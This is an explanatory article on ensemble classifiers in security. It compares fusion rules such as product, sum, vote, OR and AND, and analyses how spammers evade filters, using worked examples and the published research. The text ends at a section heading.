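# Multiple Classifier Systems in Security: Fusion Rules and Resistance to Evasion

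## Classifiers, ensembles and attackers who adapt

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Security applications usually have two classes, malicious and legitimate. Spam filters, network intrusion detectors and biometric checks (which compare a face or a fingerprint with a stored record) are classifiers of this kind. A multiple classifier system, or ensemble, contains several classifiers, called its members, and either combines their outputs or selects among them to reach one decision. Researchers first built ensembles to reduce ordinary mistakes. Security engineers later claimed that ensembles are also harder for an attacker to fool than a single classifier.

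### How a filter scores one e-mail

A spam filter first turns an e-mail into features, which are measured properties such as whether the word "pills" occurs or whether the header is malformed. In the simplest case, each feature is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent). SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, runs several hundred such yes-or-no tests, each with its own score. It adds up the scores of the tests that a message satisfies and labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold, which is 5 by default (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009, *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*).

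Suppose the pills e-mail satisfies four tests, with made-up scores of 2.5 for the word "pills", 1.8 for the malformed header, 1.2 for a suspicious link and 0.9 for a subject line in capitals. The total is 6.4, so the filter blocks it. The filter is a linear classifier, which means that it computes g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a feature and each w its weight, and compares g(x) with the threshold t.

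The filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a legitimate e-mail that the filter labels spam, and a false negative is a spam e-mail that it lets through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 7 the pills e-mail would reach the inbox, while at 3 the filter would block more spam but also more newsletters. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. In their experiments, Biggio and colleagues assigned a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message and 1 for missing a spam.

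### Why engineers combine classifiers

SpamAssassin can be seen as an ensemble, since each test is a small detector and some tests draw on a full text classifier trained on words, or as a single linear classifier whose features are the tests. Both readings are correct, so the word "ensemble" can mislead. As the 2009 chapter points out, adding up the scores of linear members just produces another linear classifier. Anything an ensemble gains over a monolithic classifier (a single one trained on all the available features) has to come from how engineers train the members or from the fusion rule, the function that turns the members' outputs into one score or decision.

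The best-established reason for combining classifiers is lower error. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) showed why a vote can help. Suppose an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9, and 60% of classifiers trained on different samples of data choose class 1 for it. A single classifier is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A vote among a great many of them almost always chooses class 1, and so is right with probability 0.9, the best any method can do on that input. But if only 40% of the classifiers choose class 1, a single one is right with probability 0.42 and the vote with probability 0.10. Voting amplifies the majority's choice even when it is wrong, so it gives no protection against an attacker who can make most of the classifiers misclassify an input.

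Engineers also combine classifiers because their data come in different kinds. A face image and a fingerprint image have little in common, so training a separate classifier on each is often simpler than training one on both. Splitting a very large feature set among several classifiers also reduces the risk of overfitting, where a classifier learns chance patterns in its training data.

The remaining reason is ease of maintenance. When spammers invent a new trick, the developers of SpamAssassin can write a test for it and give the test a score without changing the rest of the filter. They can also delete tests for tricks that spammers no longer use. Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, has a similar design, but it raises an alarm if a network packet satisfies any one of its tests.

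### Making the members different

Ten copies of the same classifier give the same result as one, so an ensemble needs diversity, meaning that its members make different errors. Engineers have three common ways to achieve this.

The most direct method is to give the members separate feature sets. For the pills e-mail, one member might examine the words of the body, another the header and a third the links. The designer chooses how to divide the features, usually by data source.

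Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", varies the training examples instead. From a training set of N e-mails, it draws N at random with replacement, so some e-mails appear several times and others (about 37% when N is large) do not appear at all. It trains one member on that sample, then repeats the draw for each further member, and the members vote. Breiman used 50 classification trees, which classify an input through a series of questions about its features. Compared with a single tree, bagging cut the error on test data by 6% to 77% across eleven data sets. The 77% figure slightly overstates the benefit, since it comes from a data set where the single tree erred on only 0.062% of cases. A more typical result was a fall from 4.9% to 2.8% on heart-disease data.

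Bagging helps only when the learning method is unstable, meaning a small change in the training data produces a noticeably different classifier. Decision trees and neural networks are unstable, while nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input from the most similar training examples, are stable. Breiman warned that bagging can make stable methods slightly worse.

In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) picked a random subset of features for each tree, set the others to a constant, and trained the tree on every training example. In her main comparison, she grew forests of 100 trees, each using half of the features. On all four public data sets, the forest was more accurate on test data than a single tree trained on all the features.

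This construction matters for security because a tree's output cannot depend on a feature the tree never received. If each member of a spam filter uses a random half of the vocabulary, misspelling "pills" changes the input of about half the members and does not affect the others. This seems to offer some protection against evasion, though Ho designed the method for accuracy, without attackers in mind.

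### What attackers do and what they know

A spammer whose e-mail about pills is blocked can write "p1lls" instead. The word test no longer matches, the total score drops from 6.4 to 3.9, and the filter lets the message through. In an evasion attack like this one, the attacker changes a malicious input after the classifier has been trained, so that the classifier labels it legitimate. Spammers also insert "good" words, which are common in legitimate mail and have negative weights in a trained text filter.

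Poisoning works earlier, on the training data. If a filter retrains itself on incoming mail, a spammer can send messages solely to mistrain it. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call attacks "causative" if they corrupt the learning process and "exploratory" if they leave it alone. The security argument for ensembles is mostly about evasion.

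How well evasion works depends on what the attacker knows. The 2014 paper lists five things the attacker may know: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function, the trained parameters (such as the weights), and any feedback from the classifier. Three situations are common in practice.

A spammer with full knowledge of a linear filter can attack it mechanically. The spammer goes through the features from largest to smallest absolute weight, removing each present feature with a positive weight and adding each absent feature with a negative one, until the score falls below the threshold. This lowers the score as far as possible for a given number of changes. Few real spammers know this much, but designers use this case because it gives the worst result they need to plan for.

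A spammer with partial knowledge might know the features but have to guess which words weigh most. Or she might train her own filter on similar mail, attack that, and hope for transfer, which occurs when an input crafted against one classifier also succeeds against another.

With query access, the spammer can send variants of her message to an account she controls and see which ones arrive. With enough results, she can reverse-engineer the filter by reconstructing its decision boundary, the line between inputs it accepts and inputs it blocks. An attacker who starts out knowing little about the filter can therefore become well informed, so a defender cannot treat the attacker's initial knowledge as fixed. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume as little as they realistically can about what will stay secret. A defence most needs testing against an adaptive attacker, who knows the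 defence and designs the attack around it.

### Why ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide

Designers usually estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They split the collected data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, repeat this for each part, and average the results. The method assumes that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the collected data, but an attacker deliberately violates this assumption.

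The 2014 paper writes the distribution of malicious inputs as a mixture:

p(x | malicious) = p(x | malicious, manipulated) · P(manipulated | malicious) + p(x | malicious, untouched) · P(untouched | malicious)

Cross-validation on collected data measures accuracy only on the untouched part. In the paper's spam example, the attacker modifies every spam message, so the untouched part has a weight of zero and the measured accuracy applies to spam that nobody sends any more. Old spam does contain tricks, but spammers meant them to evade the filters in use at the time, not the one now being designed.

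Two filters can be equally accurate but not equally hard to evade. A second filter might also give the pills e-mail a total of 6.4, but spread over eight tests worth 0.8 each. Both filters block the original message, and they might have identical accuracy on unmodified mail. The spammer needs one change to get past the first filter and two to get past the second. Biggio and colleagues call the effort needed to evade a system its hardness of evasion, and argue that designers should report it alongside accuracy because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. They and others test it by simulation, modifying the malicious test samples as an attacker would, allowing more and more changes, and measuring how quickly detection falls.

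### The security argument in four premises

The claim that ensembles resist evasion began as an intuition. Proponents of biometric systems that check several traits reasoned that an impostor would need several spoofs (fake traits, such as an artificial fingerprint) instead of one. For intrusion detection, Perdisci and colleagues wrote that evading several models of normal traffic is "intuitively harder than evading just one model". When Biggio and colleagues reviewed such arguments in 2009 they found some experimental support but no formal case. Taken apart, the argument rests on four premises:

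1. The attacker must defeat several members to get a malicious input through.
2. The members do not fail together.
3. The attacker cannot learn which members decide.
4. The cost in false alarms is bearable.

An ensemble whose design is public can do without the secrecy premise, but then the other three have to carry the whole argument.

The fusion rule determines whether an attacker must defeat several members. When SpamAssassin summed the scores, misspelling one word was enough to evade it. Suppose instead that one member scores the content of the pills e-mail (2.5 + 1.2 = 3.7) and another scores its form (1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7). Each has a threshold of 2, and either can block the message alone. The spammer now has to change both the word and the header.

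An ensemble gets the full benefit of a second member only if a single change cannot defeat both. One misspelling may defeat every member that reads the body text. Designers can measure how often members agree, but the result depends heavily on the inputs they use. Ho noted that fully grown trees always agree on their own training data, and that random points far from any real data can make trees seem to differ much more than they do on the inputs that matter. Agreement on ordinary test mail also does not show how members will behave on inputs crafted by an attacker.

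In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli made secrecy an explicit part of the argument. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, they proposed choosing the decision function at random. They proved that an attacker who weighs the expected gain from changing an input against the drawbacks will make choices that are too cautious or too risky when uncertain about the decision boundary. They conceded that too much randomness could select a poor classifier. The designer can choose the ensemble's members or weights at random once and hide them (a secret ensemble), or choose a member at random for each input (a randomly selected classifier).

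*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) gives some reason to doubt that ensembles are harder to evade than single models. It compares designs by the share of all possible inputs that would evade each one. With ten yes-or-no features, its formulas give 1 in 1,024 for a single model that checks all ten and 1 in 32 for a randomly selected member that checks five. The paper approximates the share for a majority vote over random subspaces as one half, the same as for a model that checks one feature. These counts describe idealised rules, so they are weak evidence about any trained filter. The paper's more practical objection is that hiding the model has already failed against attackers who probe it indiscriminately.

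The false-alarm premise is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve the attacker. When any member can block a message, every member's mistakes reach the user, and each member works from fewer features than a monolithic classifier would. If five members each wrongly block 1% of legitimate mail, and their mistakes are independent, the ensemble blocks 4.9% of it. Independence makes the members hard to fool together, but it also makes their false alarms add up. If all five made mistakes on the same messages, the ensemble would block only 1% of legitimate mail.

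## Fusion rules and the assumptions behind them

One of the simplest fusion rules is to block a message whenever any member flags it. Most of the others come from 1990s research on recognising handwriting, faces and voices, where nobody was tampering with the inputs. Each rule relies on assumptions about the data, and an attacker can deliberately violate some of those assumptions.

### Combining features, scores or decisions

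Engineers can combine evidence at three stages. In feature fusion, they join all the measurements into one list and train a single classifier on it. In score fusion, each member classifier turns its own measurements into a number, such as the probability that an e-mail is malicious, and the fusion rule combines the numbers. In decision fusion, the rule receives only each member's final label. *Fusion of Multiple Pattern Classifiers* (Roli, 2003) lists a further option, in which each member ranks the classes from most to least likely. Ranks help when there are many classes, as in word recognition, but with two classes a ranking holds no more information than a label.

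Combining classifiers at a later stage loses information. A monolithic classifier can learn that a bank's name in the body is suspicious only when the links lead somewhere else, which separate body and link members cannot do. Under decision fusion, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same vote. But decision fusion works with members of any type, while score fusion needs a common scale, which Roli warns is not trivial to find when one member outputs a distance and another a probability.

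Keeping more information does not guarantee fewer errors. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, found that training one classifier on all their features did not reduce errors. Madani, Georg and Ross, in *On Using Nearly-Independent Feature Families for High Precision and Confidence*, used text, audio and video features and required very high precision, such as 99% of flagged items being correct. At that precision, combining separate classifiers found substantially more of the true cases than using a single classifier. Spam filters have a similar precision requirement.

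### The product rule

Suppose three members examine the pills e-mail and estimate the probability that it is malicious. The body member gives 0.9, the header member 0.6 and the link member 0.2. What is the best overall judgement?

Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derived most of the common answers from one starting point. Let xᵢ stand for everything member i measures, and let c be a class. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the class from all the measurements together:

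P(c | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) · P(c) / p(x₁, …, xₙ)

P(c) is the prior, the share of all inputs that belong to class c. The denominator is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class is chosen. The term p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) describes how often each combination of words, headers and links occurs in a class such as spam, and there are far too many combinations to estimate the frequency of each.

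The product rule avoids this by assuming conditional independence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · … · p(xₙ | c)

For the e-mail, this means that once we know whether a message is spam, its words don't help us predict its header. Words and headers can still be correlated across all mail, because both differ between spam and legitimate mail.

Applying Bayes' theorem to each member gives p(xᵢ | c) = P(c | xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / P(c). Substituting this and dropping the terms that are the same for every class leaves the product rule, which chooses the class with the largest value of

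P(c)^(1−n) · P(c | x₁) · … · P(c | xₙ)

Each member's probability already includes the prior, so multiplying n of them counts the prior n times. The factor at the front removes the extra counts. With equal priors, this factor is the same for both classes, so the rule reduces to multiplying the members' probabilities. For the pills e-mail, the product is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 for the malicious class and 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the legitimate class. Dividing 0.108 by the sum of the two products gives a 0.77 probability that the e-mail is malicious.

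The independence assumption often fails. If a spam campaign generates every message from one template, the same words will appear with the same malformed header, and the product rule will count one piece of evidence twice. Adding an exact copy of a member that outputs 0.9 raises the combined probability from 0.9 to 0.988 without any new evidence. Kittler and colleagues admitted that the assumption may be unrealistic in many situations, but argued that it is often a workable approximation.

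### The sum rule

The sum rule keeps conditional independence and adds a stronger assumption, that no member's measurements move the probability far from the prior. Write each member's output as P(c | xᵢ) = P(c) · (1 + δᵢ), where δᵢ is small. The product rule then becomes

P(c) · (1 + δ₁) · … · (1 + δₙ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, plus the sum of the δ's, plus terms in which two or more δ's multiply each other. If every δ is small, those last terms are tiny. Dropping them and substituting back gives the sum rule, which chooses the class with the largest value of

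(1 − n) · P(c) + P(c | x₁) + … + P(c | xₙ)

With equal priors, the rule chooses the class with the higher mean probability. The pills e-mail's mean probability of being malicious is 0.567, so the rule labels it malicious.

The extra assumption, that each member's output stays close to the prior, is odd because such a member would be nearly useless as a classifier. Kittler and colleagues conceded that the assumption is unrealistic in most applications. It clearly fails for the pills e-mail, where the three δ's are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.6. The exact product of the brackets is 0.864, but the approximation gives 1.4.

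### Why the cruder rule often works better

Despite the assumptions used to derive it, the sum rule did well when Kittler and colleagues tested it. In one experiment, they checked people's claimed identities using a frontal face image, a face profile and a voice recording. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors. In the other experiment, they classified 2,213 handwritten digits with four different classifiers.

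| Method | Identity check: equal error rate | Digits: correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Best single member | 1.4% | 94.77% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 98.05% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.19% |
| Majority vote | not reported | 97.96% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.69% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 86.00% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.93% |

The identity experiment is too small to show which of the leading rules is best. It had only 37 genuine claims, so one more rejection changes the false rejection rate by 2.7 percentage points. In the digit experiment, the median rule classified only about three more digits correctly than the sum rule. The product rule's poor result is much clearer, since it did worse than all four member classifiers.

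Overconfident classifiers caused the product rule's errors. For one handwritten 6, three classifiers gave the correct class a probability of 0.97 or more, and the fourth gave it 0.00. A single zero makes the whole product zero, however confident the other classifiers are. Kittler and colleagues called the product a "severe rule" for this reason.

They also offered a more general explanation. A member never outputs the true probability Pᵢ, only an estimate Pᵢ + eᵢ. If the errors are small compared with the probabilities, they multiply a class's product by roughly

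1 + e₁/P₁ + … + eₙ/Pₙ

and its sum by

1 + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / (P₁ + … + Pₙ)

The product rule magnifies errors because it divides each one by that member's probability, which is less than one. The sum rule divides the total error by the total probability, which is usually more than one for the leading class, so the error shrinks. If all three outputs for the pills e-mail are 0.05 too low, then by these formulas the malicious class's product is about 39% too low and its sum about 9% too low. The link member, which has the smallest probability, accounts for 25 of the 39 percentage points.

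This explanation is incomplete, and Kittler and colleagues presented it as plausible or "at least a contributing factor". A decision changes only when two classes swap places, and the sum also puts the classes proportionally closer together. For the pills e-mail, the sums are 1.7 and 1.3, while the products are 0.108 and 0.032. If all three members understate the probability of malice by the same amount, the product gives the wrong label once the error passes about 0.060, and the sum does so at nearly the same point, 0.067.

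The sum rule tolerates one large error much better than the product rule. If only the link member is wrong, the product rule changes its label once that member's output falls below about 0.069. The sum rule only reaches a tie, even if the output falls to zero.

Other rules work better on other data. Van Breukelen and colleagues got their best digit results from the product when the members were linear classifiers, and from the median when they were nearest-neighbour classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier can easily output zero for a class, because it may find no example of that class among the neighbours it checks, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. *Improving Product by Moderating k-NN Classifiers* (2001) calls this a "veto effect" and uses a Bayesian prior to correct the outputs.

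### Minimum, maximum, median and majority vote

Kittler and colleagues obtained the minimum and maximum rules by further simplifying the product and sum rules. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so the minimum rule replaces the product with the smallest probability. A mean is never larger than its largest term, so the maximum rule replaces the sum with the largest probability. With equal priors, the minimum rule takes the lowest probability that any member gives each class and chooses the class for which this is higher. The maximum rule does the same with the highest probabilities.

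With two classes, the minimum and maximum rules always agree. Shipp and Kuncheva (2002) gave a short proof in *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*. Let a be the lowest probability of malice among the members and b the highest. The lowest probability for the legitimate class is then 1 − b and the highest is 1 − a. The minimum rule chooses malicious if a > 1 − b, and the maximum rule does so if b > 1 − a. Both conditions mean a + b > 1, so the decision depends only on the members with the lowest and highest probabilities of malice.

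The proof covers rules that compare the two classes. If a system instead puts an adjustable threshold on the highest or lowest score alone, the two rules differ. This probably explains why their equal error rates were so far apart in the identity experiment.

The median rule replaces the mean with the middle value, which a single extreme output barely affects. The majority vote reduces each output to a label and then counts the labels. In a two-class problem with an odd number of members, comparing the median with 0.5 gives the same answer as a majority vote, because the middle value is above 0.5 exactly when most of the values are.

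Voting needs no probabilities, but its accuracy depends on how the classifiers err. Roli notes that if they make independent errors at the same rate, below 50%, the vote's error rate falls as the ensemble grows, and that this benefit drops quickly when the classifiers depend on each other.

Even without an attacker, the choice of fusion rule can change the label. Shipp and Kuncheva gave an example in which five classifiers assign one of two classes the probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The minimum and maximum rules choose that class, while the mean, the product and the majority vote choose the other.

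### Weighted sums, OR and AND in real filters

A weighted sum multiplies each member's score by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The scores do not have to be probabilities. Roli says equal weights are best when the members are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Otherwise the designer needs unequal weights and data to set them. A simple choice is to make each weight proportional to the member's accuracy.

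Apache SpamAssassin combines its tests in a weighted sum, where each test outputs 1 or 0 and its score is its weight. The configuration manual, *Mail SpamAssassin Conf*, describes the default threshold of 5 as "quite aggressive" and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. The manual allows negative scores, and users can override the scores of individual tests.

Although SpamAssassin adds its scores, it has more in common with the product rule than with the sum rule above. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so if each score were the logarithm of the ratio of a test's firing rate on spam to its rate on legitimate mail, adding the scores of the tests that fire would multiply the evidence as the product rule does. The scores need not have these values, but like logarithms they can be any size, whereas the probabilities added by the sum rule cannot fall below zero. A SpamAssassin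 test with a score of −100 would let one legitimate-looking feature cancel any realistic total. Tests with positive scores are safer because a spammer who evades one removes only that test's points.

In 2009, Snort's fusion rule was a logical OR, which Biggio and colleagues treated as another thresholded sum. If each test counts as 1 when it fires, OR requires a total of at least 1, AND requires a total equal to the number of tests, and a majority vote requires more than half that number.

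The OR rule needs members with very few false alarms, so it suits Snort, whose tests often look for signatures of specific known attacks. The AND rule needs members that miss very few attacks, because a single miss lets the attack through.

OR is also equivalent to thresholding the highest score, and AND to thresholding the lowest. The maximum and minimum rules are different because they compare the classes. Whether a rule is called AND or OR depends on which outcome the engineer is describing. For example, a biometric system that accepts a person only if the face AND the fingerprint match raises an alarm if the face OR the fingerprint fails to match.

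### Likelihood ratios and combiners trained on data

The likelihood ratio test asks how much more often a set of scores occurs for malicious inputs than for legitimate ones:

p(s₁, …, sₙ | malicious) / p(s₁, …, sₙ | legitimate)

The likelihood-ratio test divides the probability of the members' scores given a malicious input by their probability given a benign one, and labels the input malicious if the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same scores detects more malicious inputs at the same false-alarm rate. This guarantee applies only if the designer knows both distributions, which in practice have to be estimated from examples. If the scores are conditionally independent given the class, the ratio is a product of one ratio per member. With a threshold of 1 and equal priors, the test then gives the same answer as the product rule.

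The other fixed rules make stronger simplifications, and Duin, in *The Combining Classifier*, calls them "almost always suboptimal". A designer who has training data can use it to calibrate the member classifiers' outputs or to train the combiner.

The naive Bayes combiner uses each member's past record. Shipp and Kuncheva illustrated it with three members and 100 labelled examples. For a new input, two members choose class B and one chooses class A, so a majority vote would choose B. The member that chose A had been right 68 of the 73 times it gave that label, while one of the members that chose B had been right only 18 of 34 times. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives about 0.08 for A and 0.03 for B, so the combiner chooses A. Like the product rule, it assumes that the members are independent.

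The behaviour-knowledge space method drops that assumption by keeping a table with a cell for every possible combination of labels. In the same illustration, the combination B, A, B had occurred 22 times, and 14 of those examples belonged to A, so this method also chooses A. Its weakness is the size of the table, since with two classes, ten members need 1,024 cells and twenty need more than a million, most of which would contain no examples.

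Decision templates need less data. The designer averages the members' outputs over the training examples of each class, and the combiner assigns a new input to the class whose average is closest to the members' outputs for that input.

In stacking, the designer trains another classifier on the members' outputs. This requires separate validation data, because members look more reliable on the examples they learned from than they will on new ones. Roli calls this overestimate the "experts' boasting issue".

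All of these methods set each member's influence from collected data, so they have the same weakness under attack as cross-validation. A member that performed very well on that data can end up with most of the influence.

### How one manipulated member can overrule the others

Now suppose the spammer changes the links in the pills e-mail so that they look entirely normal. The link member's probability of malice falls from 0.2 to 0.01, while the body and header members still give 0.9 and 0.6. With equal priors and a threshold of 0.5 for each individual decision, the rules give these results:

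| Rule | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.108 against 0.032: malicious | 0.0054 against 0.0396: legitimate |
| Minimum | 0.2 against 0.1: malicious | 0.01 against 0.1: legitimate |
| Maximum | 0.9 against 0.8: malicious | 0.9 against 0.99: legitimate |
| Mean | 0.567: malicious | 0.503: malicious |
| Median | 0.6: malicious | 0.6: malicious |
| Majority vote | 2 of 3: malicious | 2 of 3: malicious |
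| OR | 2 of 3: malicious | 2 of 3: malicious |
| AND | 2 of 3: legitimate | 2 of 3: legitimate |

The link member labelled the e-mail legitimate both before and after the change, so the rules that use only labels are unaffected. The AND rule had let the e-mail through even before the change. The product, minimum and maximum rules also depend on the link member's confidence.

The mean rule only narrowly blocks the e-mail. If the header member had given 0.55 instead of 0.6, the mean after the change would have been 0.487 and the e-mail would have reached the inbox. Unequal weights can also let the e-mail through. With weights of 0.4 for the body, 0.2 for the header and 0.4 for the links, the mean falls from 0.56 to 0.484.

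The veto is easiest to explain using odds, the probability of malice divided by the probability of legitimacy. With equal priors, the product rule multiplies the members' odds. The body member's odds are 9 and the header member's are 1.5, which multiply to 13.5. The link member's odds were 1 to 4, so the combined odds were about 3.4 to 1 in favour of malice. After the change, the link member's odds are 1 to 99, and the combined odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of legitimacy. If an attacker can push one member's odds close enough to zero, that member can outweigh any amount of evidence from the others. In a mean of three probabilities, one member can lower the result by at most 1/3. The sum rule lacks a veto because its derivation drops the terms in which the members' evidence multiplies.

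This sensitivity is a strength when no attacker has manipulated the data. If the link member is well calibrated, an output of 0.01 means that 99 out of 100 messages with such links are legitimate. Evidence that strong should be able to outweigh two moderately suspicious members, and a rule that ignored it would make more mistakes. The product rule is optimal when its assumptions hold, but the 0.01 applies only to messages whose links were not chosen to fool the filter. The attacker has changed how often such links occur in spam, and the link member's output is still based on the old frequency.

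Suppose, for example, that half of all legitimate mail has links like these, and about 0.5% of untouched spam does, which is why the link member outputs 0.01. If spammers now add such links to 10% of all spam, without changing anything else, about 10.5% of spam has them, and the link member should output about 0.17. With this value instead of the outdated 0.01, the same product rule gives a probability of malice of about 0.74 and blocks the e-mail.

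A designer who cannot estimate how often attackers manipulate a feature can set a minimum for each member's output. With a minimum of 0.1, the pills e-mail would have a combined probability of malice of 0.6 and stay blocked, but with a minimum of 0.05 the probability would be 0.42 and the e-mail would get through. Any such minimum also weakens genuine evidence, so a legitimate newsletter with one strongly reassuring feature becomes more likely to be blocked.

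The veto can also help the defender. Some intrusion detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like. Lecture slides from Stanford University describe how these detectors can take the mean or product of their members' normality scores and flag an input when the result is too low. If the three members gave the pills e-mail normality scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the product would be 0.032. Raising the link member's score to 0.99 would increase the product only to 0.0396, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would flag the e-mail in both cases. The spammer would also have to make the body or the header look more normal. One very low score can also pull the product below the threshold for an unusual but legitimate message, causing a false alarm.

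## How many members the attacker must defeat

The number of members an attacker must defeat depends on both the fusion rule and how many members flag the original message. Suppose a filter blocks an e-mail when at least k members flag it, and m members flag the spammer's original. To get it through, she must make m − k + 1 of them change their label. If all three members of an ensemble flag the pills e-mail, she must defeat three under OR (k = 1), two under a majority vote (k = 2) and one under AND (k = 3). If only one member flags it, she must defeat only that one under OR, however many members the ensemble contains.

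### Evasion and false alarms under OR, majority and AND

Take three members that fail independently. An attacker evades each one with probability 0.3, and each one wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. Under OR the attacker has to evade all three, which happens with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Under a majority vote she has to evade at least two, so the probability is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. Under AND one is enough, and the probability is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The false alarms run the other way:

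| Rule | Probability of evasion | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| OR | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Majority | 0.216 | 0.0003 |
| AND | 0.657 | 0.000001 |

Compared with a single member, the OR rule cuts the evasion rate to one eleventh but triples false alarms. The AND rule more than doubles the attacker's chance of evasion. Majority voting reduces both evasion and false alarms, but it lowers evasion by only about a quarter.

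These rows have very different false alarm rates, so they do not show which rule is best. A designer who can tolerate a total false alarm rate of 1% has to hold each OR member to about 0.33%, which makes the members miss more attacks. Each member could go up to about 5.9% under a majority vote and about 21.5% under AND, so it could flag inputs much more readily. OR can still tolerate a large increase in missed attacks, because the attacker would have to evade each of its adjusted members with probability 0.67 before the ensemble was as easy to evade as the original single member.

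These figures assume that the members fail independently. If they always fail together, the probability of evasion is 0.3 under every rule. Even if the three members behave identically on only a tenth of the messages and independently on the rest, the probability of evasion under OR is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.054, twice the figure in the table.

A fixed probability of 0.3 is also a crude way to describe an attacker. A spammer's chance of getting past a member depends on how much she is willing to change her message, which depends on what she stands to gain.

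### Evasion as a game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains something for each correct label, loses something for each wrong one, and may have to pay to measure a feature. The adversary gains when a malicious input gets through and pays for every feature she changes. If A(x) is the altered version of a malicious message x, her profit on that message is

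gain from the label that A(x) receives − cost of turning x into A(x)

The attacker's best response is to send a message unchanged if the filter already lets it through. If the filter blocks the message, she looks for the set of changes that would get it through with the least loss to her, and makes them only if she gains more than she loses. For example, a spammer will not rewrite an e-mail so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

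Finding the set that takes the least effort requires some computation. Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes filter, which gives each feature a score (the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail) and adds the scores. The attacker has to bring the total below the threshold with the least effort. This is a form of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, but rounding the scores makes a good approximation quick to compute. In the slowest of their experiments, it took about half a second per e-mail.

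Solving the whole game is much harder, because the number of possible strategies grows rapidly with the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues therefore restricted it to three moves. The filter trains on untouched mail, the attacker makes her best response, and the filter adjusts to that response. For each message it receives, the adjusted filter estimates how much spam looked like that originally and how much would look like that after the attacker disguised it.

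They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer's score rose by 20 for each delivered message and fell by 1 for each word she added, so she could add about 20 words to a message before it stopped being worthwhile. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it, while the adjusted filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one 164.

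The adjusted filter had a large advantage because it was given the attacker's exact costs and gains. The attacker also had perfect knowledge of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought each side could usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters.

In the version where spammers add words, the filter's results did not settle over repeated rounds but alternated between two values. The filter learned to discount the added words, so the spammer stopped using them. The next filter was then given no spam containing those words, so it relied on them again. Dalvi and colleagues suggested, as future work, that people could add new features in each round, which in an ensemble means adding members.

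### The price of evading a summed score

Biggio and colleagues took up that suggestion in their 2009 chapter. They considered an ensemble that adds its members' scores and blocks a message if the total reaches a threshold t. They assumed that the effort an attacker needs to lower a member's score equals the size of the reduction.

Let S be the total score of the original message. To get through, the attacker has to bring the total below t, so the scores must fall by more than S − t altogether. She pays for every change in a score, up or down, and therefore can't pay less than the total fall. If she lowers some scores and raises none, she pays no more than that either. Her minimum cost is therefore

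S − t

or, strictly, a hair more. The pills e-mail scores 6.4 against a threshold of 5, so disguising it costs 1.4.

Now suppose the designer adds a test that gives this e-mail another 0.8 and changes nothing else. The total rises to 7.2 and the cost to 2.2. A spammer who gains 2 from a delivered message would have disguised the e-mail before but will now give up. If a spammer still uses her old disguise, which brought the total just below 5, her message now scores nearly 5.8 and the filter blocks it.

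The attacker needs a larger score reduction to evade the new filter, but she still makes only one change and defeats one test. SpamAssassin's tests are all or nothing, so in practice she can't lower the score by exactly 1.4. The smallest reduction that works against the old filter is 1.8, which she gets by repairing the header. Against the new filter it is 2.5, which she gets by misspelling "pills".

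Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.2 would also have raised the score reduction an attacker needs from 1.4 to 2.2, without adding any members. New members are worth adding only if they raise the scores of spam more than those of legitimate mail. Biggio and colleagues argued that well-trained members would do this, and that some would even correct existing false alarms by giving legitimate messages negative scores.

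### Adding 619 tests in six steps

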